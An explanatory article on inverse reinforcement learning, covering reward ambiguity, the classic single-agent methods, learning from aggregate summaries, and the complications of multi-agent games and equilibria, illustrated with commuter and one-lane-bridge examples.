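# Inverse reinforcement learning with many agents and only aggregate guidance

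## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person, animal or machine wants by watching what it does. The learner looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, under which the observed behaviour would be a good way to collect a high total. The name comes from machine learning and dates from around 2000, but economists and control engineers had already worked on closely related problems for decades.

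### A commuter and two roads

Researchers usually state the problem using a model called a Markov decision process. For example, a commuter might drive to the office each morning by either the motorway or a river road. The *states* are the commuter's possible situations: at home, on a clear motorway, in a motorway jam, on the river road, or at the office. The *actions* are the choices available in each state, though here only home offers a real choice. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. Choosing the motorway leads to a clear run with probability 3/4 and a jam with probability 1/4, while choosing the river road always leads to the river road. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

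For a commuter who cares only about time, the *reward function* could be minus the number of minutes: −10 for a clear motorway, −40 for a jam, −20 for the river road and 0 at the office. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 81% as much as the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule for which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. "Always take the river road" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, for instance home, motorway, jam, office, with the choice the commuter made at each point.

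The forward problem is to find the best policy when the reward function is known. "Best" means the largest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and action at each step. For the commuter who counts only minutes, the motorway costs ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 40 = 17.5 minutes on average and the river road costs 20, so the best policy takes the motorway. (Both costs fall one step after leaving home, so the discount shrinks them equally and the order stands.) Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds such policies by trial and error. It has done very well where the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

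In the inverse problem, the learner doesn't know the reward. It knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and it has a record of behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes the river road every morning. If travel time alone can't explain that choice, the learner has to infer what else the commuter values. Rawat and Rust write the forward problem as a function that turns a discount factor, a reward function and a set of transition probabilities into a policy. The inverse problem is whether one can work backwards from the policy to those inputs.

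### Why not just copy the behaviour?

*Imitation learning* means learning a policy that behaves as the expert does, with or without recovering a reward function. The *expert* is the person or system whose behaviour or guidance the learner learns from. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, is a more direct way to get a machine to drive like the commuter. It trains a predictor on pairs of states and the actions the expert took in them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, contrasts cloning with inverse reinforcement learning using an expert's example routes through a city. Cloning learns a policy directly from the routes, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains them.

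Cloning is easy and often good enough, but Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, lists two problems that make each other worse: the copy has training data only for the states the expert visited, and it breaks easily when the surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where replaying an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time.

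A reward function should transfer to new settings better than a policy. Abbeel and Ng described reinforcement learning as presupposing that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is an assumption, but it has some support. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a taxi study by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), illustrates the succinctness. Their map of the roads around Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and a policy has to specify an action for every state and every destination. Their reward function needed weights on only 22 features of a route, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and the same weights served for all destinations.

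Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment on transfer that used a simulated four-legged "ant". The experimenters trained one ant by imitation and another by a method that separates the reward from how the environment works, then disabled two of the legs. The ant trained by imitation failed completely, but the reward recovered by the second method was good enough to train a new crawling gait. The second method's mathematical guarantee covers only environments without randomness, where the reward depends on the state alone.

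Economists want the reward for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so there is no past behaviour under a lower tax to copy. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists inferred car buyers' preferences under the old tax and then computed how people with those preferences would act under new tax rates.

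People also find reward functions hard to write down. Driving well, for example, means trading off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify the reward for it. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward function by hand until the behaviour looked right.

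### Where the idea came from

Accounts of inverse reinforcement learning usually start with *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page abstract that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented at a conference on learning theory in July 1998. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two needed the expert's entire policy. The third, which they thought more realistic, needed only a finite set of trajectories. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell had in mind using the method to model how humans and animals learn and to build machines that act successfully in some domain.

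Abbeel and Ng then showed that a learner can perform about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, without finding that function. Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole routes, whereas earlier probabilistic methods assigned them to individual actions. Their model allows for a noisy or imperfect expert, and they tested it on more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

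Related work predates inverse reinforcement learning. Rudolf Kalman posed an inverse problem for a class of control systems in 1964, and from the 1980s John Rust and other economists estimated the preferences behind people's sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust show that the economic models and the later entropy-based methods arrive at nearly the same equations. The largest published machine-learning application they know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

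### Too many answers

Here are four possible reward functions for the commuter who always takes the river road, and what each implies now and after the city widens the motorway so that it never jams.

| What the commuter cares about | Clear motorway | Jam | River road | Motorway on average | Best choice today | Best choice with no jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | −10 | −40 | −20 | −17.5 | Motorway | Motorway |
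| Minutes, and hates jams | −10 | −60 | −20 | −22.5 | River road | Motorway |
| Minutes, and likes the river | −10 | −40 | −8 | −17.5 | River road | River road |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |

The data rule out only the first row. The last row gives every state a reward of zero, so every policy earns zero and any behaviour, by the commuter or anyone else, counts as optimal. Ng and Russell called this kind of problem degeneracy and treated it as the key issue of the subject. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, still warn that an all-zero reward can explain the same behaviour as the true one.

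Ruling out the zero reward still leaves infinitely many rewards with the same optimal policy. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number to each state, then change the reward for every move by subtracting the number of the state the agent leaves and adding γ times the number of the state it enters. Along any route, the discounted changes cancel except for the number subtracted at the starting state. The total reward of every route from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Each way of numbering the states gives another such reward.

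By Rawat and Rust's count, observed behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward function, even when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. Economists often settle these numbers by assuming the reward of one action in each state, for example that leaving a shop without buying is worth zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it can mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

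This ambiguity hardly matters for copying the commuter on the same two roads. The jam-hater's reward and the river-lover's reward produce the same drive, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on not needing to tell such rewards apart. The ambiguity matters when the world changes, which is the case that was supposed to justify recovering the reward. After the widening, a car that had settled on "hates jams" would take the motorway and annoy a passenger who loved the river. The designers could not have predicted this mistake from the old data.

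The ambiguity worries people who hope to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines what humans want, a hope Russell has done much to promote, because a good fit to past behaviour is weak evidence that the machine has the right reward. Each classic method adds a tie-breaking rule to pick one reward. There are sensible mathematical reasons for these rules, but they don't provide evidence about the person.

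Inferring the reward is even harder when the expert has false beliefs or makes mistakes. Suppose the commuter cares only about travel time but wrongly thinks that the motorway jams every other day. If that were true, the motorway would take 25 minutes on average, longer than the river road, so the commuter chooses the river road. A learner that assumes the commuter is well informed will conclude that this person loves rivers or hates jams, when the choice came from a false belief about traffic. The learner needs an assumption from outside the data about how competent and well informed the expert is.

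More data of the same kind won't help, since a thousand more mornings on the river road are consistent with the same rewards as the first. Different data can. If the commuter stays on the river road after the motorway stops jamming, the jam-hating explanation is dead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a theorem for agents who choose with a certain kind of randomness: watching such an agent in two sufficiently different environments pins the reward down up to an added constant. (A commuter who never varies gives away less. Staying on the river road shows only that it costs less than the clear motorway does.)

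Because demonstrations are expensive, research has since turned to learning from fewer of them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it sees demonstrations. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable rough estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations whose rate does not depend on the number of available environments, and in their experiments the learner needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

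### One agent, complete records

Everything so far has leaned on two assumptions: that only one agent is acting, and that the learner sees complete trajectories.

Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning can learn from more than one expert. Ziebart and colleagues pooled the trips of 25 taxi drivers. Shah and colleagues sorted 20 unlabelled runs across a small grid into those of a "grass-lover" and those of a "rock-lover", and recovered separate preferences for each. But in both studies, each run has only one agent, and everything else in its world follows fixed rules. The commuter's one-in-four chance of a jam is one such rule. Real jams consist of other commuters, who are also choosing roads and may choose differently tomorrow because of what happened today. If enough of them give up on the motorway, it clears and the river road fills.

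Complete trajectories are also harder to obtain than the definition suggests. Every cab in the taxi data had a GPS receiver, but the readings were sparse. Ziebart and colleagues had to fit them to the road map and split them into separate trips, and they discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. A city's traffic office is more likely to have a count of the vehicles crossing a bridge than GPS readings from each one.

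The office has something closer to *aggregate guidance*, which is information from experts about a whole run or group, such as a total, an average, a target pattern or one overall judgement. Parr gives the example of figure skating, where judges publish a final score for the whole performance and the problem is to infer from such scores what the skaters are optimizing. For the commuters, aggregate guidance might be the number of cars that crossed the bridge between seven and nine, a planner's preferred split of traffic between the two roads, or an experienced controller's judgement that this morning's rush hour went better than yesterday's, none of which shows what any one driver did.

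## Where do the single agent and the full trajectory enter the classic methods?

The three best-known early methods all depend on having a single agent, and in much the same way. They depend less on complete trajectories than people often suppose, because two of the three can work from averages, and the learner doesn't need to see any of the expert's individual runs.

### No other action does better

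Ng and Russell's method, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, builds on a simple property of optimal policies: in every state, no other action beats the one the policy picks. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The agent then collects the same reward in its current state whatever it does, and its actions differ only in where they lead. If a₁ is the expert's action in state s, then for every other action a

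Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. V(s′) is the *value* of s′, the expected discounted total from s′ onwards if the agent keeps to the expert's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, derives the inequality in a few lines from the Bellman optimality condition, the standard equation for a best policy.

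V(s) is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards of the states ahead, with each reward weighted by how likely the policy is to reach that state and how soon. Every inequality is therefore linear in the rewards, so a solution can be found by linear programming, a standard and fast technique. An all-zero reward satisfies every inequality, so Ng and Russell favored rewards that separate the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible.

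For the commuter who always takes the river road, there is a single inequality:

R(river road) ≥ ¾ R(clear motorway) + ¼ R(jam).

A reward that counts only minutes gives −20 on the left and −17.5 on the right, so it fails. The jam-hater's reward passes, with −20 on the left and −22.5 on the right. The river-lover's reward (−8 on the left and −17.5 on the right) and the all-zero reward also pass.

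This line assumes a single agent in two places. First, it treats the ¾ and the ¼ as constants. When other commuters cause the jams, both fractions depend on those commuters' policies, and the learner can't write down the inequality without knowing them. Second, the "≥" sign assumes that a rational agent maximises one total. In a crowd, each commuter has their own total, and the choice that maximises it can change with everyone else's choices.

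Specifying a₁ requires complete information, since the learner has to know what the expert would do in every state, including those the expert rarely visits. Only Ng and Russell's third algorithm relaxes this requirement, by using sampled trajectories.

Researchers now call the full set of rewards that pass every such test the *feasible reward set*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe it for three kinds of expert: one who always acts optimally, one who also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, and one who merely picks better actions more often. The set never narrows to one reward, so somebody who has to act in a new environment must pick one reward from it, prepare for the worst one, or average over them. Lazzati and Metelli take the average, and show that planning with one particular reward,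 the centre of a bounded part of the set, gives the policy that does best on average. They also found that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before any data come in.

### Matching totals

Abbeel and Ng, who wanted only to do as well as the expert, assume that someone has listed k features of a state, each scored between 0 and 1, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), with the weights w unknown. The *feature expectation* of a policy π is the average discounted total of each feature over its runs:

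μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …].

For example, a single feature might equal 1 on rough ground and 0 elsewhere, with a discount of 0.9. In one run, the expert crosses rough ground at steps 0 and 2, so the discounted sum is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. In another, the expert crosses it only at step 1, which gives 0.9. The estimate of the expert's feature expectation is the mean of the two, 1.355.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward under every possible w. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most ε.

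To get that close, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the collected policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The bound on the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

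Abbeel and Ng tried this in a highway simulator, with one of them driving for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the nasty demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, so the learned policy hit cars slightly more often. Although the simulator was full of other cars, Abbeel and Ng modeled only one agent and treated the other cars as part of the environment, like the lanes.

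The method needs a single agent because step 4 solves an ordinary Markov decision process, with fixed transition probabilities and one total to maximise. The feature expectations, μ(π), are also written as a function of only one policy. On a road where other drivers respond, they depend on those drivers' policies too, so a learner that copied the expert's policy perfectly could still collect different totals if the other drivers behaved differently.

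### Probabilities for whole routes

Matching leaves a loose end, because many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues settled the matter with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to trajectories that match the expert's average features, they chose the most spread out, since any other would build in preferences that the data don't require. When every action has one certain outcome, the answer is

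P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, and θ is the vector of reward weights. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

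f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

the expert's average feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. Suppose there are two routes, one crossing a single rough patch and one crossing none, and the expert takes the rough route a quarter of the time. With a weight of zero the model predicts one half. The gradient is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the learner lowers the weight on rough ground, and goes on until the prediction is also a quarter. That happens at a weight of −ln 3, or about −1.1. At that point the feature expectations match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here as well.

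The single-agent assumption enters through the partition function Z. To compute Z, the learner sums over every trajectory the environment allows, so the set of trajectories and their rewards must stay fixed during the calculation. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic and without traffic, so a cab that chose a road segment always reached the end of it.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" offers an approximation for random environments, which multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities and assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation can be badly wrong, as it is for the commuter who hates jams. If one unit of reward stands for ten minutes, a clear motorway is worth −1, a jam −6 and the river road −2. With a 25% chance of a jam, the motorway averages −2.25, so the river road is better. But the approximation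 averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives the jam almost no weight, and it assigns the motorway a probability of 67%. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by having the agent maximise its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices, without knowing chance outcomes in advance. It still has only one agent, and can represent other people's decisions only as chance events with fixed probabilities.

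### One factor per step

Complete trajectories matter most in methods that score the expert's actions one at a time. If π_R is the policy that the learner's model predicts for an agent with reward R, the probability of a recorded trajectory is

P(s₀) × π_R(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with separate terms for each step. The starting probability and the transition probabilities don't depend on R, so they cancel when the learner compares two rewards. Only the sum of log π_R(a | s) over the steps remains. The learner can go through the record one step at a time and compute how likely each action would have been under R.

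Ramachandran and Amir based Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on a likelihood of this kind. In their model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the highest total reward the agent could still get after taking it. Combining this likelihood with prior beliefs about the reward gives a probability for every candidate reward function, whereas the other methods give only one reward function.

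Both assumptions are needed here. If part of the record is missing, the learner has to add up the probabilities of every way of filling the gap. With two possibilities at each of 20 missing steps, there are more than a million trajectories. And if a second, unrecorded driver helps to determine the next state, the transition probabilities no longer drop out, because they depend on that driver's policy and therefore on a second unknown reward.

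Scoring each action separately also has a known flaw. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. A per-step model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy over whole routes gives each a third. On the taxi data, the whole-route model did modestly better than the per-step model. Its best guess covered at least 90% of the actual distance on 53.0% of trips not used for training, compared with 50.4% for the per-step model and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route.

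### Averages are often enough

In its survey of earlier work, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) lists feature expectations as a separate kind of input and describes them as a summary of the paths. This is more accurate than the paper's abstract, which says that traditional methods apply only to state-action paths. The abstract follows the usual account, in which inverse reinforcement learning needs complete trajectories and anything less calls for new methods.

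Abbeel and Ng's formal statement of the problem takes the expert's feature expectations as given and doesn't mention trajectories. Maximum entropy inference works the same way. For demonstrations that share a start and a destination, the average log-likelihood is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the data appear in it only through the average f̃. An expert could hand over the number 1.355 and keep both runs private. A taxi firm could do something similar by supplying the start and end of each trip, along with fleet-wide totals for the 22 road features, without revealing any driver's route. Both methods therefore already accept a form of aggregate guidance. (Someone who knows only how long each trip took doesn't have even the feature expectations, which is a harder problem.)

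This convenience depends on having the right features and a reward that is linear in them. Suppose the two runs had gone differently, with one meeting rough ground at steps 0 and 1 (1.9) and the other at step 2 (0.81). The mean is again 1.355, so matching it can't distinguish this pair of runs from the original pair. But if the expert is worried about two rough patches in a row, because that is what breaks an axle, this pair contains what the expert wants to avoid and the original pair doesn't. The designer would have to think of "second rough patch in a row" beforehand and count it as a separate feature. Likewise, if the expert cares about noise and nobody measured it, matching will reproduce a quiet route only by luck.

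Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest difference. They also suggest avoiding the error by using a separate feature for every combination of state and action, since any reward in the standard model is linear in those features. But the summary then becomes a table of how often the expert took each action in each state, with some 900,000 entries for the Pittsburgh road map. Anyone with that table can work out the expert's policy in the states the expert visited by dividing each entry by the total for its state. A short summary is safe only when the designer already knows a good deal about what the expert might care about.

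### One driver or twenty-five

"Single agent" can mean that only one agent acts in the environment, or that all the demonstrations come from one source. The methods above require only one agent to be acting, but they can often use demonstrations from several sources, as with the 25 taxi drivers. Ziebart and colleagues called the drivers' pooled reward a "collective utility function", though it may not match any individual driver's reward.

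Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, worked out when such pooling is safe. In their model, each teacher's reward weights are a shared underlying set plus random noise. Every teacher acts optimally for their own weights in the same environment, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. The benchmark is a policy that picks a teacher at random before each run and does what that teacher would do. With enough teachers and long enough trajectories, any method that matches the average feature expectations, including Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy, performs about as well as this benchmark, judged by the underlying reward.

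For ten features, a discount of 0.9 and a 95% chance of coming within 1 of the benchmark's total reward, the formula gives about 266,000 teachers, each observed for 44 steps. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer teachers may be enough in practice.

A randomly chosen teacher's policy is also not the best one, and adding teachers doesn't close the gap. For noise with a bell-shaped distribution, Noothigattu and colleagues show that the gap is at most a multiple of the number of features times the noise's standard deviation. They also prove, contrary to their expectation, that no method can always do better, even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, noise splits the teachers equally among three actions. Two rewards with different best actions produce this same split, so even infinitely many teachers could not reveal which reward was the true one.

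Pooling is reasonable when the teachers want nearly the same thing and differ only by chance, and when the learner need only do as well as a typical teacher. It fails when the teachers' preferences really differ. The average of the grass-lover's and rock-lover's runs describes a walker who is fairly keen on both, and who may not exist. Shah and colleagues separated the two groups by alternately estimating which group each run probably belongs to and refitting each group's weights. To learn the preferences, this method needs each run's feature totals but not its individual steps. The average over all the runs would be useless for this sorting, because it can hide the disagreement between experts, though it is harmless when there is only one.

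Demonstrators may also share a goal but differ in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. They find every reward under which a demonstrator stays within that limit, then keep only the rewards that pass for every demonstrator. Suppose one commuter takes the river road and is at most 3 minutes worse off than they could be, while another takes the motorway and is at most 1 minute worse off. The first commuter's 3-minute limit brings back the reward that counts only minutes, under which the river road takes 2.5 minutes longer than necessary. The second commuter's choice and limit rule out both the jam-hater's reward and the river-lover's. Together, the two commuters leave minutes-only as the only reward in the earlier table that isn't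 zero everywhere, even though the first is choosing badly.

Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving set can only shrink as demonstrators are added. They also prove that it can approach the set of rewards that explain an ideal expert, even when no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided the demonstrators' mistakes together rule out every wrong reward. They construct cases in which maximum entropy, with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, stays wrong by a fixed amount while their method comes arbitrarily close. The method's weakness is that somebody has to supply the declared limits, and a limit set too low excludes the true reward. The behavioural data can be aggregate, since the method uses only the discounted frequency with which each demonstrator visits each state and action.

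Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recover a separate reward for each agent. They assume that each agent's tendencies to choose particular actions are a blend of a few shared patterns. The method can then estimate an agent's reward in a state it never visits from the behaviour of agents who do visit, provided those agents together display all the shared patterns there. In three simulated domains with 128 agents, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 in states the agent itself had never visited, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 when each agent was fitted separately. Naive pooling also did poorly, because it covers more states by treating all agents as identical. Tran and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real behaviour, and it needs records that label every action with the agent who took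 it and the state it was taken in.

It also models each agent as if it were the only one in its environment. Tran and colleagues motivate their work with a planner who closes a train line and wants to predict how commuters with different tastes for speed, cost and crowding will re-route. The planner has to supply the transition probabilities of the new network. But crowding on the remaining lines depends on where all the commuters go, which is what the planner wants to predict.

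## What goes wrong when several agents act at once?

The planner's difficulty arises with only two drivers. Each morning A and B reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same time, and each has to cross or wait without knowing what the other will do. If one crosses while the other waits, the driver who crosses gets 3 and the driver who waits gets 1, because the bridge is free afterward. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both cross, they collide and each gets −10.

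| | B crosses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses | A −10, B −10 | A 3, B 1 |
| A waits | A 1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |

Suppose A waits every morning while B crosses. A learner that uses a classic method and ignores B records one state, "at the bridge", and one action, "wait". The only inequality it can infer is R(wait) ≥ R(cross), so it can conclude that A likes waiting. It then predicts that A will also wait when B is away. But A waits only to avoid a collision, and when the bridge is empty A drives across, because crossing alone is worth 3 and waiting is worth nothing.

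### Games and equilibria

The standard model for this situation is the *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. All n agents choose their actions at the same time, and together these determine the probability of the next state:

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Each agent i tries to maximize its discounted total reward, where its reward function, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), can depend on every agent's actions. The bridge is a very small Markov game with one decision and no later steps.

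An agent's *best response* is the policy that gives it the largest expected total reward while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A's best response is to wait if B crosses (1 rather than −10) and to cross if B waits (3 rather than 0). *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the general point that a Markov game has no single optimal policy, since each agent's best response depends on the others' policies.

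A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If Jᵢ is agent i's expected total, πᵢ its policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of all the others, the condition is

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

The bridge has three Nash equilibria. A waits while B crosses, B waits while A crosses, or both choose at random. If B crosses with probability p, A expects 3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p from crossing and p from waiting. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 3/14, or about 21%. The payoffs are symmetric, so A also crosses with probability 3/14. Both drivers do badly when they randomise. They collide about one morning in 22, both wait on 62% of mornings, and each gets an average payoff of only 0.21.

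Someone who knew all the payoffs exactly would still not know which of these three to expect. For a single agent, the reward function and the environment determine the best behaviour, apart from ties. In a game they may not, which weakens the case for recovering rewards, because the reason for recovering them was to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

Drivers can also coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose a fair coin toss each morning determines which driver sees a green light and which sees red. The driver with green knows that the other has red, so crossing brings 3 and waiting brings 0. The driver with red gets 1 by waiting and −10 by crossing. Neither gains by disobeying the light, and each averages 2. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a way of drawing joint actions under which no agent gains by deviating from its assigned action, given what its signal reveals about the others.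 A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents choose independently in each state.

Agents acting independently may not be the common case. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) noted in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rules by which agents adapt separately lead to a correlated equilibrium, not to the stricter Nash equilibrium. Suppose a traffic light lets one of two drivers cross each morning, and each driver crosses half the time. A learner that fits each driver separately and doesn't record the light will predict a collision one morning in four, even though the drivers never collide.

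### Can B count as part of the road?

There is a good reply to all this. If B's policy stays fixed, B can be part of the environment, like the weather. The transition probabilities that A faces are then an average over what the others do,

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other agents' possible actions a₋ᵢ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the result as a proposition: with the other agents' policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any single-agent method is sound. The others can even act on their memories of the past, so long as those memories are finite and count as part of the state. (If the agent can't observe the memories, it faces a harder problem with hidden states.)

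The reply corrects the mistake about A. Once the learner takes into account that B always crosses, it can infer that A was choosing between letting B past and colliding. It can then correctly conclude that A prefers letting B past. What A would do at an empty bridge can't be determined from the record, so a careful learner would leave that open.

Economists who study competition between firms have long used a similar approach. They first estimate each firm's policy, such as when it enters a market, invests or leaves, directly from data. Then they look for payoffs that would explain those policies. *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) lists two advantages of this two-step method: the economist doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium, and multiple equilibria cause fewer problems.

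*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) says that single-agent learning is enough if the opponents aren't learning, but can fail against an opponent who adapts to what has happened so far. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, if the other agents' policies change between runs, the agent's transition probabilities and rewards change too. The usual guarantee for Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error method, then no longer applies. Better programming won't restore it, because the model wrongly assumes that those probabilities and rewards stay fixed.

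If the council closes the bridge for a year of repairs, the payoffs will be the same when it reopens, but they don't determine which agent waits, and B might have lost the habit of crossing first. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes multiple equilibria as an important remaining challenge for economists, especially when they predict what would happen under changed conditions. A tiny change in a model's parameters can take it from having one equilibrium to having many. Treating the other agents as part of the environment therefore works well for explaining what one agent did, but much less well for predicting what a group will do next.

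### Joint actions multiply

The alternative is to model all the agents together, but the size of that model grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions in every state. With two choices each, two drivers have 4 joint actions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. The number of joint states grows in the same way if each agent has its own state.

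Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues ran into this problem with only four traffic signals in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Each signal could let traffic through in four ways, and its state recorded whether the traffic waiting for each way was low, medium or high. One signal therefore had 3⁴ = 81 states, but all four together had 81⁴, or about 43 million, with 256 joint actions in each. This was too large to solve as one problem, so they solved a separate inverse problem for each signal and passed the resulting rewards to a central controller, which maximised their weighted sum.

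The central controller turns the group back into a single agent, so the method needs no equilibrium. This suits traffic signals owned by one city better than it suits two drivers who both want to cross first. In simulation, queues stayed nearly constant under the learned controller and grew sharply under the expert. However, the expert was a hand-written list of rules, so there was no true reward to compare with the learned rewards.

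### Replacing "optimal" with an equilibrium

Other researchers kept the agents' rewards separate and looked for rewards that would put the observed behaviour in equilibrium. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) used correlated equilibrium. Its conditions, written directly, multiply the unknown rewards by the behaviour the learner is trying to estimate, which makes them awkward to solve. The researchers found equivalent conditions, based on observed behaviour, that are convex and therefore much easier to solve.

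Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, brought in Nash equilibrium and neural networks. Their method, MA-GAIL, trains a classifier for each agent to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and trains the learner's policies to fool the classifiers. If several Nash equilibria exist, the theory selects the one with the most random behaviour, which it assumes is unique. In the bridge example, this is the 3/14 equilibrium, in which the agents sometimes collide, rather than the one in which A waits.

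"Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests its method, MA-GAIL, in small simulated worlds with two to four agents, and in a task where walkers carry a plank together. In one world, an agent that can't move has to direct another agent to a goal that only the first one knows. The version of MA-GAIL that assumes a shared reward reached the expert's level there with 200 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning was still well below that level with 400.

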